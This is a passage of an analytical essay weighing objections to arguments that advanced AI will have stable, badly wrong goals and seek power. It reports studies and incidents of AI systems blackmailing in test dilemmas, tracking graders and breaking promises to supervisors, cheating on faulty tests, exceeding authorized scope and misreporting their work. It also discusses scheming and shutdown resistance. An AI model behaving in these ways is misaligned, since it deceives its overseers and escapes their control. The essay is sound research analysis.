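The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected to that further inference. For any agent, we can define a utility function that gives it 1 point whenever it does what its program would make it do in that situation, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes this function by behaving as it already does. A robot that twitches at random maximizes such a function, and nobody can pump money out of it, yet it has no goal in any ordinary sense. We therefore can't predict what a system will do from knowing only that it maximizes *some* utility function.

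The construction works because the function scores whole histories, including the agent's own actions. If it scored only the final state of the world, random twitching would usually do badly. But the coherence argument gives no reason to assume that an AI cares about final states.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts the logic but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The most convincing connection is training. Developers usually score an AI on results, and a system that wastes resources going in circles will get worse results than one that doesn't. Training will tend to remove the circling, along with any odd preference for it. This is a good reason to expect AI to care about outcomes, but it depends on how developers train AI, not on mathematics alone. Shah accepts this. His objection undercuts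 only one argument for the goal premise, and he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

In another reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued against Shah that coherence is a pressure that builds up over time. A system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to repair them, so a slightly goal-directed system may make itself more goal-directed.

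In her later essay, Grace doubts that a system's repairs to its own preferences would reliably make it more consistent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, but is now indifferent between bananas and pears, so it is exactly as inconsistent as before. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones. More generally, she argues that nobody has measured how strong the pressure toward goal-directedness is, or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require.

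### Agents with incomplete preferences

Shah disputes what people infer from the conclusion, whereas Thornley denies step 1. He examined the theorems that AI safety writers cite for it and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about exploitation. "Dutch book" arguments show only that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can be led into a guaranteed loss, and they place no limits on the agent's preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

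Thornley thinks advanced AI might violate completeness without being worse off for it. He imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. A person may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it, just as adding a dollar to one of two $10 pots would. But the extra dollar may make no difference. Thornley calls this lack of both preference and indifference a preferential gap. No utility function can represent an agent with such a gap, because it would have to give the album the same score as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar.

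A money pump can work on these agents too. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album for both, and the agent, having no preference, may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept again. It now has the egg but has lost the dollar.

Unlike the agent with circular preferences, this one did not have to make the losing trade. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg with a dollar, the agent then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. He shows that this policy protects against every money pump for completeness. It also never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from them. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published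 money pumps for all four conditions in 2022, but those for the other three assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

*Why not subagents* replies that the gaps wouldn't last, because systems with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves in advance to choices that fill them. Thornley answers that the argument covers only one decision rule, under which the system treats its preferences as several utility functions and rejects any trade that one of them ranks as a loss. That rule can produce dominated strategies, but his own policy avoids them and leaves the gaps in place.

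The need for foresight is a more serious weakness. Real agents rarely know what offers are coming, and without that knowledge Thornley's policy can leave an agent with only options worse than one it gave up. He replies that such a loss comes from ignorance and doesn't show that the agent's preferences are flawed. That is a fair defense of the agent's rationality, but developers care about performance, and training in an unpredictable world might still favor systems with fewer gaps in their preferences. When a critic in the discussion under *There are no coherence theorems* challenged Thornley to describe a highly intelligent, powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, he replied that he was working on it.

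Step 2 can be questioned as well. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales also concludes that the argument fails. A flaw may not be worth fixing if no one can find it, or if it costs the system only a cent a year. Supporters can reply that a superintelligence would spot and fix any flaw that people could spot, so it would at least look coherent to them. But an agent following Thornley's policy would look unexploitable too, without maximizing anything.

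These objections defeat the coherence argument as a proof that AI will maximize utility, but they are much weaker against the claim that AI will have stable goals. An agent may have no preference between an egg and an album and still strongly prefer staying switched on to being switched off. Such an agent can be dangerous if one of its few preferences is for control over people.

### What buyers want

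The economic argument is that customers will want goal-directed AI because it is useful. This argument is for a lower degree of goal-directedness and doesn't depend on any theorem. Grace notes that a system without goals might do almost the same thinking, but a person would have to plan the work and ask for each piece. Goal-directed AI automates the planning, which is often the expensive part.

Grace objects that commercial pressure also works against goal-directedness. If a powerful maximizer with a slightly wrong goal would be a catastrophe, then a weaker one would cause smaller unpleasant surprises, and customers who can't state exactly what they want would avoid it. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success by unforeseen means. Grace expects the market to settle on systems that do much of what users want with tolerable side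 effects. She adds that these systems would probably still have more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

AI systems could be quite capable without being strongly goal-directed. Grace describes a household robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The rules reliably produce a tidy house, but nothing in the robot looks for new ways to tidy or tries to make the robot more consistent. She also imagines a more sophisticated AI that behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts, but it doesn't invent technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behavior.

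In one future she sketched in 2022, demand was mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. That part of her picture is out of date. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by a critic who writes as RobertM, points out that the leading companies are working hard to build systems that can solve very difficult problems over long periods. This is strong evidence of demand for systems that complete tasks. It is less clear whether customers also want systems with stable goals of their own, and few would have a reason to. Still, developers can get more persistence than they intended. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models took its assigned test far beyond its intended limits, according to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

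There are two serious replies to Grace. First, buyers' average preferences are a poor safeguard if many groups can build advanced AI and a single zealous system would be enough for a takeover. Second, if AI reaches superintelligence by repeatedly redesigning itself, the result may depend on which designs survive that process rather than on what customers preferred at the start. Grace's objection is strongest if AI develops gradually, with companies selling each generation and customers returning the systems that misbehave, so it depends partly on the speed claim being false.

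### How consistently current models behave

All these arguments are predictions, and researchers have begun to test one of them. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noticed that fears about misaligned superintelligence assume it will be "supercoherent", with all its behavior serving one goal. Humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are a "hot mess" of inconsistent and self-defeating behavior, so very intelligent machines might be too.

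Three years later Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, joined a team that tried to measure this. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The measure of interest is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

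error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model that picks the same wrong option every time scores 0, and a model whose error is all variance scores 1. A more accurate model can have a higher score. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.20, of which 0.08 is variance, and a larger one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance. The larger model has half the error, but its error-incoherence is 0.6 instead of 0.4.

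The team tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions meant to reveal dangerous attitudes. For the software repairs, the team recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

In every setting, errors were more scattered on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. To control for it, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those above and below the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were noticeably more scattered.

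The results for model size were more mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest group of questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers call that trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. The larger of these models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to identify the target before they learned to pursue it reliably.

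Averaging can reduce scatter. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging 32 of them would leave about 1/32 of it. The bias didn't change. But an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts this way, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues concluded in an accompanying blog post that incoherence increasingly dominates AI failures as tasks get harder. On this view, future AI disasters would look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a bad goal.

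RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with whether an AI is dangerous. It would class a model with a variance of one-thousandth and a bias of one-millionth as almost totally incoherent, even though that model hardly ever goes wrong, and a broken model that gives every question the same answer as perfectly coherent. He also reads the results on size differently, finding that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the researchers replied that some of the writing had overstated the work's implications for superintelligence, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Another commenter observed that a nematode worm may be more coherent than a person, but a civilization of orcas would much rather live next to the worm.

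The control for difficulty also misses a possible confound. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answer choices look plausible than a short one can. If so, answers would vary more across longer attempts because of the question format, and the result would be weak evidence about the models.

An even larger limit is that Hägele and colleagues studied tasks where they believe the training objective matched what people wanted. The doom argument is about cases where it doesn't match, and there they worry that consistent pursuit of the wrong objective would come to cause most of the errors as models improve. Their findings are evidence against the idea that greater intelligence automatically brings supercoherence, but only weak evidence against stable goals, since a system can fail often on hard problems and still tend in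 the same direction over many attempts.

### What is left at each degree

None of the objections is a reason to doubt that advanced AI will complete long tasks. Companies are already building systems to do this and have strong commercial reasons to continue.

The claim that advanced AI will maximize utility is false if taken literally and unproven as an approximation. Shah and Thornley have refuted the main argument that mathematics guarantees it. Any doom argument that derives an AI's behavior from that of a perfect maximizer therefore needs evidence that real systems will come close enough to one.

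Takeover scenarios require AI systems with stable goals, and whether advanced AI will have them remains an open question. Training on outcomes gives a reason to expect stable goals in some systems, and a takeover doesn't require them in most. Grace's argument about buyers is a reason to expect fewer such systems, but it weakens if AI improves itself quickly or if many groups build it. The most useful evidence would come from running agents on long, unrelated tasks and looking at where they depart from their instructions. If the departures keep leading to the same unrequested outcome, the premise that advanced AI will have stable goals will be much better supported than it is now. If they show no common pattern even as tasks lengthen from hours to weeks, critics will have an objection that rebuts the premise, which they mostly lack at present.

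## Objections to the claim that its goals will be badly wrong

The misalignment premise requires errors far worse than Thorstad's example of an AI that slightly overvalues green tea. Supporters of the premise argue that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, that bad goals vastly outnumber good ones, that evolution failed at a similar task, and that even nearly right goals could produce a terrible future. Critics have an answer to each argument, and several studies from 2026 help judge between the two sides.

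### What orthogonality shows

The orthogonality thesis answers people who expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to be kind automatically. Bostrom, who introduced the term, observed that an intelligent member of a social species might be loyal to its group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* grants that this is a reasonable point about what is possible. It objects that writers on AI risk then treat the thesis as a point about what is likely, which makes hostile AI look more probable than the argument can show.

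The complaint is fair. AI developers try to choose their systems' goals, and orthogonality doesn't tell us how often they will fail.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make a more ambitious objection, that the standard argument for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. One of them later summarized the argument for LessWrong readers in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. It has two premises:

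1. Superintelligent AI is possible and would be out of human control.
2. Almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal.

The conclusion is that a superintelligent AI might have a goal that conflicts with human existence. According to Müller and Cannon, premise 1 requires *general* intelligence, the full range of human thinking, including thinking about which goals are worth having. Premise 2 requires *instrumental* intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to a given goal. They argue that the conclusion follows only if both premises are about the same kind of intelligence, but then one premise is false, because a general intelligence could question a foolish goal and a merely instrumental one need not escape control. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

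Supporters of the doom argument can reply that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Carlsmith's version requires only systems that beat the best humans at work that brings power, such as hacking, persuasion and strategy, which are all skills at finding means to an end. Such a system might also discuss ethics expertly without being motivated by it. If it did examine its goals, it would need a standard to judge them by, and the most obvious source is the goals it already has.

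This reply answers the charge of ambiguity, but it doesn't show where an AI system's reflection would lead in practice. Modern AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including moral argument, so reflection might tend to lead them toward values that people would recognize. Whether it does depends on how training works, not on the meaning of "intelligence".

### Counting possible goals

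Supporters often use a counting argument to move from the claim that an AI's goals could be badly wrong to the claim that they probably will be. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to AI, the argument is that a superintelligent AI could have any of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with human survival. Unless training strongly favors those goals, the AI will probably have a different one.

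On this view, good behavior in training doesn't narrow down a system's possible goals enough, because many goals would produce it. A system might behave well because it wants to help, or because it wants approval. It might also want something unrelated and behave well only until it can escape or gain power. AI safety researchers call this scheming.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a network has to sort inputs into two classes, and each input consists of ten yes-or-no features. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and the training data contain the correct answer for 1,004 of them. The number of different rules that fit all the training data is

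2²⁰ = 1,048,576

because each of the 20 remaining inputs could go either way. Only one of those rules is right about all 20, and only 211 are right about 18 or more. A rule drawn at random would do no better on the unseen inputs than a coin toss. Counting therefore predicts that networks will overfit, which means doing well on their training data and badly on everything else. In practice they often do well on examples they have never seen, because training doesn't draw rules at random. It strongly favors some over others, and the number of alternatives says little about which ones it favors.

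One response is a weaker, "hazy" version of the argument, which drops the assumption that all goals are equally likely. The claim is only that, with so many kinds of goal possible, it would be surprising if training produced the intended one. But Belrose and Pope point out that an equally hazy argument would lead us to expect overfitting, and that prediction also fails.

A better reply is that engineers have largely learned to control overfitting by collecting more data, adjusting their methods, and testing each network on examples they held back. But someone who worried about overfitting before these techniques existed would have been right to worry. Work on the goals of advanced AI may be at that earlier stage, and it is harder to realistically test what an AI does once it can seize power.

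The parallel is also better evidence about ability than about goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always on the right during training, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. It had learned to play well, but for the wrong goal. This supports the worry about misaligned goals but gives little support to the counting argument, because the problem was that one simple alternative goal fitted the training levels, and the developers could have excluded it by moving the coin.

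In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were supposed to have before giving them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the documents. Supporters of the counting argument are therefore right that good behavior in training doesn't determine an AI's values. But the outcome isn't random, because developers can influence which values the AI adopts.

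Belrose and Pope's objection undercuts the counting argument, and the replies don't restore it. To show that bad goals are likely, supporters need to identify a particular wrong goal that training tends to favor.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and they support this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored organisms that left more descendants, but it produced humans, who invented contraception and can understand what selection favored without making it their aim. Training adjusts a system until it scores well, so it may similarly produce a mind that cares about something other than the score.

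*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to their book, objects that they use an analogy where they need evidence and don't offer a theory that data could refute. This is a fair criticism of the book's method, but a prediction can be hard to test and still be right.

Quintin Pope, who also co-wrote the criticism of counting arguments, objects to the analogy between evolution and AI training. Evolution changed genes, which set up the brain's ways of learning and its sources of pleasure and pain. But people acquire most of their particular values during their own lives, and evolution doesn't supervise that learning. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the network that will later act. Pope thinks it is better compared to the learning a person does in a lifetime.

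On this view, contraception is also a poor example of a mind that learned in one environment and then behaved unexpectedly in a new one. People alive today learned their tastes in a world that already had contraceptives and ice cream, not in the world of our distant ancestors. They like ice cream because they have eaten it and enjoyed it. A developer who doesn't want an AI to acquire a taste for something can avoid rewarding it.

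Pope's objection makes the analogy much weaker as a forecast. Developers can also do what evolution couldn't, such as examining a half-finished system and changing its training. But supporters can still make the more modest claim that training can produce unintended goals. Learning within a lifetime also goes wrong. For example, parents who reward a child for good grades may end up with a child who loves learning, one who wants praise, or one who cheats. And humans remain an example of minds that know what a process selected them for and don't pursue it, which shows that this is possible, though one example can't show how often it happens.

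### How near is near enough?

Supporters of the claim argue that getting an AI's goals nearly right in training may not be enough. Yudkowsky claims that human value is fragile: leaving out one component could ruin the result. If an AI's goals included everything people want except relief from boredom, the future that best met those goals might be a single perfect moment repeated forever.

Grace answers with a comparison to faces. A picture of a person without a nose looks badly wrong, so in this sense faces are fragile too. But image generators that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. A system that learns from a huge number of examples is more likely to make small errors throughout, and Yudkowsky's example doesn't show that small errors are disastrous.

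Grace also argues that a range of values, rather than one exact set, could be good enough. People's values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values lay within the human range, its control of the future might be no worse, on average, than control by some other person. Some values outside that range are ones people would reject, but ordinary incentives can keep them in check, as they do with most selfish humans. Incentives would probably restrain a very capable AI less well.

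The question is therefore how far the learned values are from the intended ones. Grace calls this gap *d*, and nobody knows how large it can safely be. Limited training data make *d* larger, but more data can shrink it. The exception is a scheming system that only pretends to have the intended values, because its real ones could be almost anything. If developers avoid scheming, Grace thinks *d* may well be very small. She has trouble describing a slight error that would be catastrophic, but she suggests one candidate, in which an AI notices how little people do to change the world, concludes that they want it to stay as it is, and crushes every attempt to improve it.

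The main weakness of the comparison is that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an AI with power might look for the best possible future by its own standards. A program that searches for the image that scores highest on a learned face detector often finds a pattern that no person would take for a face, because the search exploits any small flaw in the detector. Similarly, an error in an AI's values that made no difference in everyday cases could determine which extreme future it preferred. But this reply assumes an AI that comes close to maximizing utility, and the coherence argument doesn't establish that there will be one. Grace's comparison is more convincing for an AI that searches less for extremes.

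In a December 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, Carlsmith suggests that an AI with quite alien motives could still be safe, provided that it follows instructions in the situations that matter. Similarly, a client can trust an accountant who shares none of the client's interests but would never steal. If Carlsmith is right, developers can fail to give an AI most human values and still avoid doom, as long as the AI reliably refuses to take power.

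### Knowing what people want

Predicting human writing requires a good model of what people want, and language models can already explain human values in detail. Some optimists take this as a sign that the problem is nearly solved, but such knowledge is useful for almost any purpose. A con artist, for example, needs to understand what an elderly person cares about as much as a nurse does. Whether a model acts in line with the values it understands depends on which uses of that understanding later training rewards.

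In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's models on the company's constitution, which describes how its model Claude should act and why. They worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. They found that models that remembered more of it also gave better answers to open questions about their values and did better on a test in which they were tempted to blackmail someone, which suggests that the models had partly absorbed the content.

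However, the match was incomplete. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with much better overall behavior. Knowing the right values and acting on them tend to go together, but in some experiments further training improved recall of the constitution without improving the answers to open questions.

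### Does alignment training carry over?

If an AI trained to behave well in a few situations also behaves well in very different ones, that is evidence against the misalignment premise. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its assigned goal by using blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the tests, and gave it different kinds of extra training. The amounts in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

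| Extra training | Amount | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Good advice to *users* facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

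The advice was the least similar to the tests, because the AI only discussed someone else's problem, but it was as effective as a set about 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehavior rose to 19%.

Another experiment used documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. Together they reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

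These results support Pope's view that developers can find a failure and train it away, and they are hard to explain if an AI's goals are close to a random draw. But the obvious method, training on dilemmas like those in the tests, lowered the score on those tests without reducing misbehavior in a separate, broader audit, which made the problem harder to see. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating, and that Anthropic's audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action.

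Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, now spends much of its time investigating real misbehavior. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

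Lindsey's post describes a team's plans and gives no failure rate to compare with the figures from Kutasov and colleagues. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct method carried over poorly. Together they suggest that good behavior can spread to new situations but often doesn't. This is a problem for Grace's hope that learned values will be close to the intended ones, because a model can be very close to them in the situations it trained on and much further away elsewhere.

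### A wrong goal that training may favor

The counting argument failed because it didn't identify a wrong goal that training tends to produce. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, studied a plausible one, reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one behave the same way, so their training scores don't distinguish them.

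To separate them, the researchers changed the models' beliefs. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks, and trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership or users preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was

grader gap = rate of a behavior when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite

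The documents had to put the grader and users in conflict. If they had said only that the grader liked a certain style of code, a helpful model might have guessed that users liked it too. The researchers chose training over a simple instruction because a model might disbelieve the instruction or recognize it as a test.

They first tried the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but it was unreliable for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during one long run of reinforcement learning, which aimed to increase capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

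| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also had a much larger gap than the early one in a test where it could falsify official reports. Across 14 coding tests, its choice between equally good styles of code increasingly followed the grader's preference, while conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, had a fairly stable effect. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. In one selected transcript, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, but it still made its promise and broke it.

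This supports the misalignment premise more strongly than any count of possible goals. It also makes Belrose and Pope's parallel less reassuring, because a model that tracks the grader can do well on new tasks for the wrong reason. More data may not reduce Grace's *d* either, since the tendency grew with training in this run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a mathematical framework which predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, and tracking the grader is one of them. But Kutasov and colleagues found that variety in safety training helped good behavior carry over, so the effect of variety seems to depend on what the varied tasks reward.

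The evidence is limited to one model family, without the safety training that a released model would receive. The late version was also honest 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a company that rewards the right things could still get good behavior while its grading is accurate. A goal of pleasing a grader is wrong, but it isn't obviously incompatible with human survival. The power premise covers whether that goal would lead an AI to seize control of the grading.

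### Cheating that spreads

Released models also break rules, and how often they do so can depend heavily on the other agents around them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Agents could pass the faulty test only by writing code that returned the answer it expected, which the instructions forbade.

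Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Most of this increase came from a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

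Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbors, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

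The models' training did not change during these experiments. Vaid concludes that developers can miss misaligned behavior if they test agents only in isolation. This fits Lindsey's observation that alignment training may work only in narrow contexts. It also makes a low misalignment score less reassuring when the test covers only one agent.

But this cheating is weak evidence that the models have stable bad goals. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The agents seem to have copied what their group accepted or used a method that worked, and these motives may disappear when the situation changes.

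One model, Claude Opus 5.5, was an exception. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, the result supports the claim that better training can make a model resist pressures that other models give in to, though the study included only one Anthropic model and only programming tasks.

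### A model that OpenAI did not release

Alignment can lag behind capability. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had expected the model to power ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from the following month. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that Astra did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within the scope that users had authorized and of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

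OpenAI was trying to build a well-behaved model and got one that was worse in two important respects, which counts against the idea that each generation of AI will be better aligned simply because it understands people better. But the company's tests caught the problem, and it gave up a planned product as a result. Critics who expect developers to notice and correct failures can cite this as a success, at least for failures that show up in tests before release. The reports give no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how far Astra fell short.

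### From current models to superintelligence

Tests of current models are inherently limited because an AI that can't succeed in taking power has little reason to try, whatever its goals are. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations where an AI could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs." Developers can't safely practice on these situations, so good behavior has to carry over from harmless ones on the first attempt. Kutasov and colleagues did get good behavior to carry over from advice to action, but the AI in their tests could do no real damage if it failed.

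Some people who worry about advanced AI accept that today's models behave well. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub (2025), argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". He thinks the choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what an average human would want is a close call, and that he would probably pick Claude. If he is right, Grace's *d* may already be small enough in some models. He remains very worried about future models, so more examples of good behavior from current ones would not by themselves change his mind.

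It is also difficult to extrapolate from bad behavior. If a programmer games a faulty test, we wouldn't conclude that the programmer doesn't care about human life. The 2026 studies found models that please graders, follow their teammates and exceed their instructions, sometimes while knowing that their developers would object. None of the studies found a model with a stable goal that leaves no room for people.

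The misalignment premise is therefore neither proven nor refuted. The evidence suggests that current training leaves some goals partly wrong, and that developers can reduce some of these errors once they find them. A superintelligence's goals would be *badly* wrong only if errors grew with capability faster than developers learned to remove them. The o3 experiment is evidence that one kind of error can grow during training, and the work on Claude is evidence that developers can learn to remove another, but neither measured which process is faster.

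## Objections to the claim that misaligned AI will seek power

A model that tries to please its grader endangers humanity only if that goal leads it to take power over people. The power premise is that badly misaligned AI would do this. Some critics think a machine would not want power unless someone built that desire into it. Others accept that power would be useful to an AI but doubt that an AI would go as far as disempowering everyone.

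### The missing drive to dominate

Steven Pinker has argued for years that fear of an AI takeover comes from projecting human motives onto machines. A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quotes his complaint about people "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the reasoning. Natural selection produced both humans and gorillas, and favored organisms that destroyed their rivals when they could get away with it. AI comes from a different process, so it isn't clear why it would want to dominate anyone. In September 2026, Pinker repeated in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", including the one in which AI turns human bodies into paperclips.

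Supporters of the doom argument agree that intelligence alone creates no ambition, which follows from their own orthogonality thesis. They reply that the power premise doesn't depend on an evolved drive. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death or wish to rule, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Pinker's objection therefore rebuts only the idea that AI would want power for its own sake. It does weaken the common comparison with human conquerors, who had evolved drives as well as practical reasons. Practical reasons alone probably lead to conquest less often than their history suggests.

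AI could also acquire such drives through a selection process of its own. An academic paper with the same title, *The Selfish Machine*, opens with a warning from Ilya Sutskever that, if developers don't program advanced AI correctly, natural selection will favor systems that put their own survival first. Natural selection would require AI systems to vary and multiply without much human control. At present, companies choose which models to develop further, which is more like dog breeding. Breeders usually select for obedience, but a company might also keep a model because its customers had become too dependent on it.

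### Three claims in one thesis

In his 2012 statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers directly from the usefulness of certain means that many intelligent agents will pursue them. Thorstad treats these as two separate claims and distinguishes both from the stronger claim that the doom argument depends on.

| Claim | Content | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realization | Power would help agents reach many different goals | Money is useful for almost any plan |
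| Goal pursuit | Many intelligent agents will pursue power | Most people work for pay |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | Many will pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity | Hardly anyone tries to rule the world |

Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent usually has several goals, so the usefulness of power for one of them doesn't determine what the agent will do.

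A supporter can reply that Thorstad has these scruples because he is a fairly decent human being, while the power premise concerns AI that is already badly misaligned. This is fair, but it shifts much of the burden of proof back to the misalignment premise. Thorstad describes two faults that would be serious enough to support the power premise. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent considers some kinds of human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, an agent values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity.

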